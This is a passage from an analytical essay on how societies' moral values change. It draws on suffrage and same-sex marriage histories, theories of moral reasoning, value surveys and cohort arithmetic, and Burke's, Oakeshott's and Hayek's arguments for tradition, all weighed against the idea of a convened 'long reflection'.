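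A right could also be lost, as happened in New Jersey. The state's 1776 constitution gave the vote to all inhabitants with fifty pounds of property, including unmarried women and widows. Wives could rarely vote, since a wife's property generally belonged to her husband. In 1807 the legislature limited the vote to white men. Legislators complained of electoral fraud, and the change also suited the party in power. No mass movement had won or defended women's right to vote. New Jersey women did not fully recover it until 1920.

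### Same-sex marriage and the Irish Convention

In 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to let same-sex couples marry. In the United States the change came through a contest between courts, legislatures and voters. After a Hawaiian court suggested in 1993 that refusing such marriages might be unconstitutional, Congress passed a law in 1996 that denied them federal recognition. Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage in 2004 on the orders of its highest court, and that November voters in eleven states approved constitutional bans.

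Some places changed direction more than once. California's highest court allowed same-sex marriage in May 2008, 52 per cent of voters banned it that November, and federal courts ended the ban in 2013. Maine's legislature allowed it in 2009, but about 53 per cent of voters repealed the law before it took effect. In 2012, about 53 per cent of Maine voters chose to allow it. The United States Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, by five votes to four.

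Explanations for the change differ. Many more gay people were living openly, so more people knew that a friend or relative was gay. Figueroa and Fouka cite research that links the shift to the AIDS epidemic, which led gay Americans to organise. Contraception and easier divorce had also weakened heterosexual marriage's ties to childbearing and permanence, so couples who could not conceive together no longer seemed so obviously outside it. Support rose in surveys both before and after the court rulings, so judges may have followed opinion as much as led it.

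Ireland reached the same result by a different route, which included a small organised reflection. In 2011 Labour, which wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage, formed a government with Fine Gael, which was larger and more cautious. They agreed to refer the question, along with several others, to a Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens chosen at random to reflect the population, 33 politicians and an independent chairman. Over a weekend in April 2013 the members heard experts and campaigners on both sides and discussed the question in small groups, and 79 per cent then voted to recommend changing the constitution. The government promised a referendum, and in May 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved the change.

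The Convention's main contribution was probably to give a hesitant government a reason to call the referendum on same-sex marriage. Polls had already shown majority support before the Convention met, and its 100 members could not have changed many minds among nearly two million voters. The Convention had also narrowly recommended lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, but 73 per cent of voters rejected that proposal on the same day as the marriage referendum.

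Other convened bodies also played a part in these histories. Parliament held hearings on the slave trade from the late 1780s, and abolitionists in Plymouth used a description from the hearings to make the famous diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that sex between men in private should no longer be a crime, and Parliament agreed ten years later. The Dutch government had a commission of experts examine same-sex marriage before it legislated. None of these bodies was anything like a long reflection. But the strong version of the substitute view holds that nobody need convene a reflection at all, and its best examples include some useful convened bodies. Those examples fit better with the version that treats convened bodies as a complement to ordinary politics.

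### Contention and bias

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied abolition to find out how societies learn that they are wrong. In an abstract published by Ohio State University, she asks how anyone can claim moral progress without assuming that present beliefs are right. She proposes judging the process by which people reach a conclusion instead of the conclusion itself. Medical researchers trust a trial more when neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, because this guards against wishful thinking. Anderson thinks moral conclusions likewise deserve more trust when people reach them by methods that correct for known biases.

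Anderson is most concerned about the bias of the powerful. In Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that they make the rules in their own favour and then assume that everyone accepts them. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than hired workers in the North. People's behaviour, rather than argument, settled the question. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. Anderson takes morality to consist of principles that people can jointly accept, so she counts each escape and each tool a slave broke as evidence that enslaved people did not accept slavery.

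Anderson uses "contention" for all the ways people press such complaints, from petitions and boycotts to strikes and open resistance. Contention has to disrupt ordinary life, because otherwise the powerful can ignore it. Without contention, even sympathetic philosophers are unreliable. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women at once, but proposed to free slaves over decades to protect the economy and the owners. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. She also treats emancipation as an experiment. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried out systems of free labour, and how freed people shaped the meaning of freedom by contesting the terms.

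Anderson's account is attractive to defenders of the substitute view because the correction happens in politics and the people with most at stake supply the evidence. Her test also needs fewer moral assumptions than the verdict that slavery was wrong, but it still needs the assumption that everyone living under a rule should have a say in whether it is acceptable, which slaveholders denied.

One difficulty is that contention changes what the powerful do by making their position harder to maintain, so they may give in without changing their minds. After the American Civil War ended slavery, southern whites built segregation within a generation, and Anderson thinks that the racism that justified slavery has not gone away. Another difficulty is that some of those a society wrongs, such as animals, young children and people not yet born, can't petition or strike. Many countries have laws that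 protect animals and children, so contention by the victims is not always necessary, and much of Anderson's evidence comes from a single struggle. But if she is even partly right, gradual change should work worst for those who cannot contend.

### Whether reasoning caused the change

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give the most developed account of how reasoning produces moral progress. They call the main process consistency reasoning. A person notices that she judges two cases differently and can find no morally relevant difference between them. She must then either revise the judgement she finds harder to defend or accept the inconsistency, which means giving up any claim to a good reason for either.

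Someone might think that two women should not be allowed to marry because they cannot conceive a child together, yet have no objection when a man and woman in their seventies marry. Once she notices the inconsistency, she has to find another reason or change one of her judgements. Noticing it does not settle which judgement she should change, and she could conclude that old people should not marry either. Kumar and Campbell expect progress only when people also have accurate beliefs about one another, above all about what members of other groups are capable of and how much they suffer. They believe such progress lasts longer than progress by drift or imitation, because people can see the reasons for it.

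Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that nobody has good evidence for this or similar theories. They distinguish two ways reasoning might cause moral progress. It is a direct cause if it changes enough individual minds to change society, and an indirect cause if it changes only a few minds and the new belief then spreads in other ways, such as through prestige, conformity, law or economic pressure. Kumar and Campbell, like most philosophers who credit reasoning with moral progress, claim that it is a direct cause.

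Part of the case for this comes from psychology. Kumar and Campbell cite three studies of the order in which people consider moral dilemmas. In one, people judged whether it was right to kill one person to save five, sometimes by pushing him and sometimes as a side effect of flipping a switch. People who considered pushing first were more likely to rate the two cases alike, which Kumar and Campbell attribute to an effort to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the studies measured consistency reasoning, and that other explanations are at least as good. The effect was also small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, while a person who stops believing that slavery is just moves from one end of the scale towards the other. Small changes might accumulate, but only if people reason about moral questions often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that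 establish either.

The rest of the case comes from history, and it must meet three conditions. First, the people who gain better knowledge must be the same people who gain better moral beliefs. If 30 people in a town of 100 learn how slaves live and 30 turn against slavery, these could be the same 30 people or two separate groups, and the town's totals would be the same. Second, the knowledge must come first. People who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but this could be because less prejudiced people seek more contact. Third, no other factor can account for both changes, and education, personality, rising wealth and pressure to conform all might.

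Even if knowledge changed people's moral beliefs, it may not have done so through reasoning. Research on contact between groups suggests that contact reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and that knowledge of the other group matters less. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the evidence should not change anyone's estimate in either direction. They think psychologists could test consistency reasoning properly, but that the historical argument cannot be made for now because nobody recorded the data it would need.

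They are right about direct causes, but their standard is so demanding that no explanation of abolition would meet it, including those of Williams and Anderson. Their argument therefore does not favour any rival explanation. It also leaves the indirect route open, and abolition seems a fair candidate for it. A handful of Quakers opposed slavery on principle and gave others arguments, information and a way to join the movement. Newly rich manufacturers gave it influence, and Parliament made the new norm compulsory. John Newton, a devout Christian, had no scruples about the slave trade when he captained slave ships. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it in horror only late in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

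The substitute view does not strictly need reasoning to be a direct cause of moral progress. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer argues that progress happens mainly in institutions rather than individual minds, and that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He thinks new ideas, social movements, technology and larger societies all push in that direction, and that institutions preserve the gains so later generations do not have to win them again. If he is right, the second premise could hold even though few people reason their way to better values.

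However, the forces that spread good ideas also spread bad ones. Prestige and law helped sustain slavery for centuries before they helped end it. Sauer therefore needs some reason why these forces favour improvement over the long run, and the reversals in France and New Jersey show how much bad change the filter lets through. Both reversals fit Kumar and Campbell's claim about durability, because neither right rested on wide conviction among the people with the power to take it away. Two cases cannot establish that claim, and a mass movement also protects a reform more simply, by supplying voters who would punish anyone who tried to undo it.

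### Counting the failures

Abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage became famous examples of moral change because the reformers won, so they are a biased sample. The rate at which gradual change corrects moral errors is the number of corrections divided by the number of all errors, including those that nobody has noticed yet. These three successes could have happened whether gradual change corrects most moral errors or very few.

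A fairer test would pick a past date and follow every cause that reformers then saw as progress. American reformers of 1920 had just won women's suffrage, and the year before, many of the same people had won a constitutional ban on alcohol. They had campaigned for both with similar methods and similar moral confidence. Americans repealed the ban in 1933, and it is now a standard example of misguided reform. Many educated people at the time also counted compulsory sterilisation of the "unfit" as progress. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue about whether the spread of liberal values points to moral truth, one speaker argues similarly that an observer in 1750 could have looked back on three centuries of European expansion and concluded that history tends towards colonialism.

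Factory farming is the most important unresolved case. Tens of billions of animals a year live and die in conditions that many people condemn when they see them, and most of those people go on buying the meat. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017) draws on abolition for advice to campaigners against animal farming. The comparison may be too hopeful, because enslaved people could revolt, escape and testify, and the British public could give up slavery without much change to daily life. The speaker in the dialogue expects people to start respecting animals as soon as somebody invents a good substitute for meat, and then to wonder how anyone could have farmed them. If that happens, factory farming will probably be counted among the errors that gradual change corrected, even though the substitute will have caused the correction.

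## What surveys say drives value change

If a good substitute for meat could change what people think of factory farming, then material conditions can change values without any new argument. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a much broader claim, that people's values depend largely on how secure they feel, especially while growing up. If he was right, values will keep changing, but it is less clear that the changes will correct moral errors.

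### Security and values

Inglehart set out his theory in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971). His scarcity hypothesis is that people give most of their attention to their most important unsatisfied need. His socialisation hypothesis is that people form their priorities when young and keep them for life. Together, these predict that when a country grows rich, its values change little at first, because most of its adults grew up poor, and then change over several decades as younger generations replace them.

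In 1970 interviewers in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium found the age gap that Inglehart expected. Older people, who remembered war and depression, cared more about material security and order, while younger people cared more about political liberties. Inglehart later called these priorities "materialist" and "post-materialist". He acknowledged that the young were also better educated, which might explain part of the gap.

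For his index, interviewers show people four goals for their country over the next ten or fifteen years and ask for their first and second choices. GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)* lists the goals as keeping order in the country, holding down prices, giving the public a bigger say in what the government decides, and protecting free speech. Someone who picks order and prices counts as a materialist, someone who picks more say and free speech counts as a post-materialist, and everyone else is mixed. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so if people chose at random, two-thirds would be mixed, a sixth materialist and a sixth post-materialist. Researchers often report the percentage of post-materialists minus the percentage of materialists, so a country with 30 per cent post-materialists and 20 per cent materialists scores +10.

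One of the index's four goals is fighting rising prices, so the index moves with inflation. *A Refined Inglehart Index of Materialism and Postmaterialism* corrects national averages for this and finds that low inflation and low crime both raise the score. A trend towards post-materialism remains after the correction, and economic growth alone does not explain it.

Inglehart's *Post-Materialism in an Environment of Insecurity* (1981) argued that the gap in values between young and old came far more from generational change than from ageing, but that the mid-1970s recession also significantly affected everyone. Inglehart and Abramson's *Economic Security and Value Change* (1994) controlled for inflation and unemployment and found a trend towards post-materialism in all eight West European countries with two decades of data.

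Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, used similar European data but disagreed about the cause. They found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. Only economic conditions at the time of the interview affected them, and education explained why young people scored higher on postmaterialism. Europeans who came of age after the Second World War scored, if anything, lower if they had grown up in richer years.

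This disagreement matters for the substitute view because education could lead to moral learning, while a comfortable childhood doesn't give anyone a reason to value free speech. But schools also pass on the opinions of teachers and classmates, and the surveys cannot separate that influence from moral learning.

### The world surveys

In later work, such as Inglehart (2007), post-materialism became one part of a wider shift from "survival" to "self-expression" values, which include trust in other people and tolerance of homosexuality. Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, prefers the term "emancipative values", meaning support for people's freedom to run their own lives. His index runs from 0 to 1 and measures support for independence in children, equality between men and women, choice over divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and a say in public decisions.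 He thinks wealth and security lead people to these values, which then help bring about participatory democracy.

The evidence comes mostly from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, and its partner, the European Values Study. Each wave interviews a fresh sample in every country. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the latest completed joint wave covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*, an eighth wave of the world survey began in January 2024, and the first national results are appearing. diaNEOsis, a Greek research organisation, has published answers from 1,200 people interviewed in spring 2025. Global comparisons still stop at about 2022.

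In 2024 researchers published an analysis of 40 questions asked in all seven waves, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. Countries had moved apart on 27 of the questions. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation of countries' average answers grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Countries diverged most on the questions closest to Welzel's emancipative values.

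Between the first time interviewers asked and the latest round, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about level in Asia and Africa. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, but rising income did not have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

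The gap between Canada and Hong Kong therefore grew by half. But acceptance also rose by about half of its starting level in both places, so Hong Kong may be changing in the same way from a lower base. If every country follows the same path and some start earlier, the spread between them will grow and later shrink. Most of the divergence came in the first five waves, and it has since levelled off, which fits this reading. Pakistan's move towards obedience doesn't fit it, and neither do the Middle Eastern countries where people have become more religious as they have grown richer.

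Moral learning should bring groups with the same evidence closer together. Since 1981, films, schooling and the internet have given countries much more evidence in common, yet their views on personal freedom have moved apart. This is evidence against the hope that humanity is gradually converging on better values by pooling what it knows. It is not conclusive, because some governments restrict what their citizens can read, and people in some countries may hide their acceptance of homosexuality from interviewers because admitting it is risky.

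### The arithmetic of cohort replacement

If people keep the values of their youth, a society changes mainly through cohort replacement. A short formula gives the speed:

yearly change in support = r × (n − d)

Replacement of older adults by younger ones changes support for a cause by r(n − d) percentage points a year, where r is the share of adults replaced each year, n is the percentage support among those coming of age, and d is the percentage support among those who die. If 1.5 per cent of adults are replaced each year, and support is 50 points higher among newcomers than among those who die, support rises by 0.015 × 50 = 0.75 points a year. At that rate, a cause needs about 27 years to gain 20 points.

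American opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster. Gallup (2026) has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise such marriages as valid. In 1996, 27 per cent of American adults said yes. The figure was 42 per cent in May 2004, 60 per cent in May 2015, and 71 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 69, 68 and, in May 2026, 65 per cent.

Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 to 71 per cent over 26 years, in which about 39 per cent of adults were replaced at the rate assumed above. Even if every newcomer had supported it and everyone who died had opposed it, replacement would have raised support by only 39 points, less than the actual rise of 44. The real gap between the two groups is much smaller than this assumes. In 2026, support was 78 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 52 per cent among those aged 55 or over, a gap of 26 points. The gap between 18-year-olds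 and people at the end of their lives is probably wider, so a range of 26 to 50 points seems fair.

| Change in support, in percentage points | 1996–2022 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed by Gallup | +44 | −6 |
| Expected from replacement, 26-point gap | +10 | +2 |
| Expected from replacement, 50-point gap | +20 | +3 |
| Left for adults changing their answers | +24 to +34 | −8 to −9 |

More than half of the rise therefore came from people who were already adults and changed their minds, or at least their answers. The recent fall must also have come from existing adults, because generational replacement was still pushing support up. Each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so part of the fall could be noise, but support has dropped three years in a row. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent in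 2026.

People's survey answers can change without their convictions changing. In March 2004, 33 per cent of Americans told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be valid, compared with 42 per cent in May and 32 per cent in July. The answers shifted because interviewers asked other questions about gay rights first in May, but not in March or July. In its main series, Gallup always asks those questions first, so the trend is sound, but roughly a tenth of Americans seem to have held views loose enough for question order to change their answers.

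### How settled adults are

Polls like Gallup's interview different people each time, so they cannot show who changed. Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested 183 measures of opinion and behaviour for signs of lasting change. It used panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, which interviewed people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

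Their method depends on what people do after they change an answer. Someone who says yes in the first interview and no in the second will probably say no again in the third if she has really changed her mind. If her view is settled and one of the two answers was a slip or a passing mood, she is about as likely to say yes as no. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about 129 should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. The difference is 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample.

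Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures, and lasting change involved no more than 5 per cent of people on any measure. On some questions, such as whether people can be trusted, all the lasting change was among people aged 30 or under. Researchers who applied another method to more than 500 questions found even stronger evidence that adults' views are settled.

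Gay rights were the most striking exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change among adults, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in those years, but mostly through cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that gay rights were different because the issue's prominence led more people than usual to reconsider their views.

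The method would miss a shift that moved everyone the same way by the same amount. If 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, the shift would amount to about 13 per cent over 26 years, which is more than replacement achieves with a 26-point gap. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also cites evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions, such as becoming a parent. Its own model, tested on six long-running panels, allows for both early imprinting and later change. Adults seem to change slowly, and most readily on subjects that affect their own lives or get heavy news coverage.

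### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Comparing countries on an index assumes that answers to its questions are related in the same way in each country. Someone in Sweden who accepts divorce is likely to value independence in children as well. If the two answers are unrelated in another country, their sum doesn't measure the same thing there. *World Values Survey*, a review of research on the fifth, sixth and seventh waves, identifies this as a limit on comparison, because cultures differ in how they interpret the values they are asked about. A 2026 analysis of Southeast Asia found broadly shared dimensions of moral and political opinion, but in Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand, optimism about science and democracy formed an extra dimension.

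Inglehart and Welzel replied to such criticism that an index is useful if it predicts what it should, such as how democratic a country is. But wealth predicts democracy too, so an index that only tracked wealth would also pass this test. The criticism applies less to changes over time within one country, where people are likely to misread a question the same way in each wave. The fall in the number of Australians who want obedient children is therefore firmer evidence than any ranking of Australia against Pakistan.

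It is also unclear whether wealth causes emancipative values. Rich countries have more of them, but people who value independence and trust strangers may build richer economies, or an older feature of a society, such as its religion or law, may cause both. One way to check is to test the socialisation hypothesis, which predicts that each generation's values will match the conditions of its own youth. Duch and Taylor tested that prediction and it failed, at least for the countries and years they studied. Many other things also change alongside income. Hong Kong, for example, passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected people's values in ways that nobody can separate from the effect of growing richer.

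### Backlash

For several decades the theory seemed to predict steady liberalisation in rich countries. Then authoritarian and anti-immigrant parties began to win large shares of the vote. Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris argued that particular people support these parties because of a cultural backlash, in which older and less secure generations react against the values of the young. They argued that the parties are stronger than they were thirty years ago because security has fallen, since most of the gains from growth have gone to the top while many other people have lost income and job security, and immigration has risen.

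They need the second part because cohort replacement steadily removes the people who are supposed to be reacting. Critics doubt both parts, questioning whether generations differ enough in their attitudes to produce such a reaction, whether the parties' voters are especially old, and whether economic loss explains who votes for them.

The recent fall in American support for gay rights is a small but useful test. If insecurity were the main cause, support should have fallen among people of every party, because the high inflation of 2021 and 2022 hit all of them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage has barely changed among Democrats and independents. Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support, according to Gallup, fell from 55 per cent in 2021 and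 2022 to 37 per cent now.

An 18-point fall in four years is much too fast for cohort replacement to explain, and its concentration in one party suggests that people were following their party. But part of the fall may not reflect changed opinions, because some Republicans who supported same-sex marriage may have left the party. Kiley and Vaisey found that party allegiance is one of the things adults do change permanently.

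Support for anti-discrimination laws has shifted along less partisan lines. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) found that 68 per cent of Americans support laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations, down from 80 per cent in 2022 and slightly below the 71 per cent of 2015. Support fell by 14 points among Republicans and 13 among independents, and stayed fairly stable among Democrats. Neither insecurity nor party loyalty fully explains this pattern.

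### If values follow security

Inglehart's theory gives the substitute view mixed support. A defender can say that security helps people reason well. Inglehart thought hostility to outsiders was realistic where people did not have enough to live on. On that view, a rich society drops a prejudice because the conditions that once gave it some basis no longer hold. That would be a kind of moral learning, but it would explain only why people stop fearing outsiders, not why they come to see that slavery or cruelty to animals is wrong in itself, whatever they must give up to stop it.

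It also makes the gains conditional on security, because values that rise with security can fall with it, even without a new argument against them. Some of the fall would be quick, like the effect of the 1970s recession, and the rest would come through cohort replacement. If a long slump left newcomers 20 points less tolerant than the people who were dying, tolerance would fall by 3 points a decade. Cohort replacement therefore protects a society's values through a short crisis but prolongs the effects of a long one, because people who grew up in the bad years would keep their priorities for another fifty or sixty years.

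Same-sex marriage is the best evidence in these surveys that many adults can change their minds, so that public opinion can shift without one generation replacing another. The polls don't measure how many of them did so for good reasons, and the fall in support since 2023 suggests that some were following the people around them. Kiley and Vaisey's explanation is that opinion changed fast because the issue was prominent, and the public can attend to only a few issues at once. So even if most people were persuaded on same-sex marriage, most moral errors would have to wait for public attention, or for cohort replacement to correct them at less than a percentage point a year.

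## Tradition and undesigned order as guides to values

Much of the value change that surveys record seems to involve little reasoning, since people respond to how secure they feel, to their party or to the news. A supporter of the long reflection could take this as a reason to hold one. Several political thinkers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that customs nobody designed often contain more good sense than a group of clever people could reason out, and that a society should be wary of anyone who offers to work out its values from scratch.

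### Burke and Oakeshott

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, made the classic case for relying on tradition in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). The revolutionaries were replacing their country's old laws, provinces and church arrangements with new ones derived from general principles, and Burke thought they were discarding something they would not know how to rebuild. He wrote that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on what whole nations have accumulated over centuries. He even defended prejudice, by which he meant judgements that people inherit and act on without working them out, because a person in an emergency has no time to reason from first principles. He accepted reform, but wanted reformers to repair what they had inherited one part at a time and keep the rest. Around 1780, for example, he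 had drafted a plan to regulate the slave trade and gradually end slavery.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott explained in *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) why general principles leave so much out. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they learn only by doing something alongside someone who already knows how. A cookery book contains technical knowledge but is of little use to someone who has never been in a kitchen. Oakeshott's "Rationalist" believes that only technical knowledge counts, and so judges a custom by whether anyone can state the reasons for it. If Oakeshott is right, people in a long reflection would compare only the values they could put into words, and would lose much of what they knew about living together.

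### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, proposed a mechanism for the argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he asked whether one authority could plan an economy as well as many people planning separately. The facts that a planner needs exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in different people's heads. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties are to let this week. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

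Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices coordinate people. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and people who use tin begin to economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what caused it. People "stumbled upon" the price system, in Hayek's phrase, rather than designing it, and learned to use it without understanding it. He thought the same was true of language and of most of what people inherit from their culture. By following rules whose meaning they do not grasp, people benefit from knowledge that none of them has individually. He later used the term "spontaneous orders" for working patterns that arise from many people's actions without a designer.

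Friedrich Hayek applied the idea of undesigned order to morals in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Most people keep moral rules voluntarily, so someone with a strong enough reason can break one and put up with the neighbours' disapproval. If the result is good, others may copy it, and the rule slowly changes. A law that everyone must obey leaves less room for such experiments. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) he added that many rules survive because the groups that followed them did better than other groups. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), parts of which his editor may have written, applies this to honesty, property and keeping contracts. According to the book, these rules let millions of strangers cooperate, and the groups that happened to adopt them grew and drew in outsiders. The title's conceit is the belief that people could have designed such an order, or could now design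 a better one.

The three writers disagreed about a good deal. Oakeshott complained of Hayek that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", but was still the same style of politics. Their ideas nonetheless combine into one argument:

1. The knowledge that people need in order to live well together is scattered among them, and much of it is tacit, meaning that they can act on it but cannot state it.
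2. Moral rules that have lasted a long time contain some of that knowledge.
3. No assembly could collect it.

Therefore values should change through many small departures from custom, which other people copy when they turn out well.

If this argument works, it is the best available support for the substitute view's fifth premise, that a convened reflection would not be worth holding.

### The case of manioc

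In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a practice that its users could not explain. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the passage. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds people where other crops do badly. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate them into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of the day on this work.

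Boiling the roots would be easier, and it removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling or baking fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in them. Over years, that can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who examines the procedure critically, decides that its purpose is to remove the bitterness, and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. She gains time for her children, but many years later the family falls ill, and she is unlikely to identify the cause. Henrich calls such a procedure "causally opaque". He thinks this one arose because people copied the healthier and more successful members of their communities for generations, without knowing which of their habits mattered.

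Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans act on faith. The hard work comes early in the process and has effects that anyone can taste. The last step, waiting, takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether waiting made any other difference. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, which Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have come to like that taste only because their bread has always had it. Nobody can rule this out without offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

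If Henrich is right, the tradition contains knowledge about health that no user has, whereas Mercier and Morin's account would mean that the Tukanoans chose the practice for reasons they understood and were protected from slow poisoning by luck. The anthropologist Manvir Singh supports the second kind of explanation more generally. His paper *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* argues that people keep and pass on whatever seems to them to work, which explains shamanism as well as tools such as spears. A healing ritual that looks effective will spread whether or not it heals anybody. *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025), a later paper by Singh, notes that human societies reliably develop strikingly similar traditions, including magical and religious ones. So when many societies arrive at the same custom, the similarity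 may show only that people everywhere find the same things convincing.

People can also know a custom and still break it. A reader of Mercier and Morin pointed to a case in *Factfulness*, by the Swedish physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. The high price, the kind of signal Hayek admired, led them to give up a rule that had protected them.

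### What could do the work of prices

Moral knowledge is clearly scattered. In the eighteenth century, the people who knew most about slavery were slaves. But scattered knowledge has to reach people who can act on it. In Hayek's account of the economy, prices do this. Morality's closest equivalent is approval and disapproval, which are much poorer signals. Someone who keeps using expensive tin pays for it himself, so the price reflects choices that cost people money. Expressing disapproval usually requires little sacrifice, and people often do it because they expect others to disapprove. Some of the British officers who shunned colleagues for refusing to duel may have thought duelling absurd.

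Prices also reflect people's wants as they are. Hayek described the economic problem as how best to use resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", and prices reflect those ends only in proportion to the money people spend on them. In the Atlantic slave trade, the price of a slave reflected the demand for sugar and the risks of the voyage, but not what slaves knew about slavery, because they were neither buyers nor sellers.

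Migration is a better signal, since people's moves from one society to another give some evidence of how each treats them. Elizabeth Anderson used slaves' escapes to the northern states in a similar way. But people also move for higher wages, and the people a society treats worst are often the least free to leave.

An assembly can sometimes collect scattered moral knowledge that markets and custom have failed to pass on. At the parliamentary hearings on the slave trade, sailors and ships' surgeons described the inside of slave ships to members of Parliament, who could change the law but had mostly never seen one. Researchers can sometimes recover tacit knowledge too. The Tukanoans could not say what each step of their procedure removed, but Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide that remained after each one.

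Hayek could reply that scientists studied manioc only after people had used it safely for thousands of years, and that no assembly could examine every custom in the same way. He granted that experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but thought this only shifted the difficulty to choosing the experts. The third premise is therefore true of a whole culture at once, and it is a good reason not to replace one wholesale. It is a weaker objection to a long reflection, which would leave most customs alone. A rule against settling other star systems for now doesn't depend on local knowledge, such as which steamers are half-empty, and no inherited custom covers it, because nobody has ever tried to settle one.

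### Survival and goodness

The second premise relies on a tradition's survival being a sign of hidden wisdom. The University of Notre Dame essay objects that selection favours whatever helps a community survive and reproduce, which need not be moral, true or pleasant. Manioc makes the inference look safer than it is, because everyone who eats the bread wants to avoid paralysis. The habits of healthy families are therefore good ones to copy, and the people harmed by a bad recipe would stop spreading it. Slavery, by contrast, lasted for thousands of years, and the people whose success others copied were not the people it harmed.

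Hayek conceded in *The Fatal Conceit* that traditions selected in this way are not necessarily good, just as cockroaches do not have moral value because they have survived for so long. He argued that billions of people now depend on the order that certain traditions made possible, and that many would die without it. This argument supports property and contract, which helped make that order possible, but leaves open whether any other old rule deserves respect.

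Long-lived rules have some authority because a rule that has lasted for centuries has probably not ruined the people who kept it, and there is no such evidence for a new rule. But when one group sets the rules and another is harmed by them, a rule's survival suggests only that it has not ruined the group that set it.

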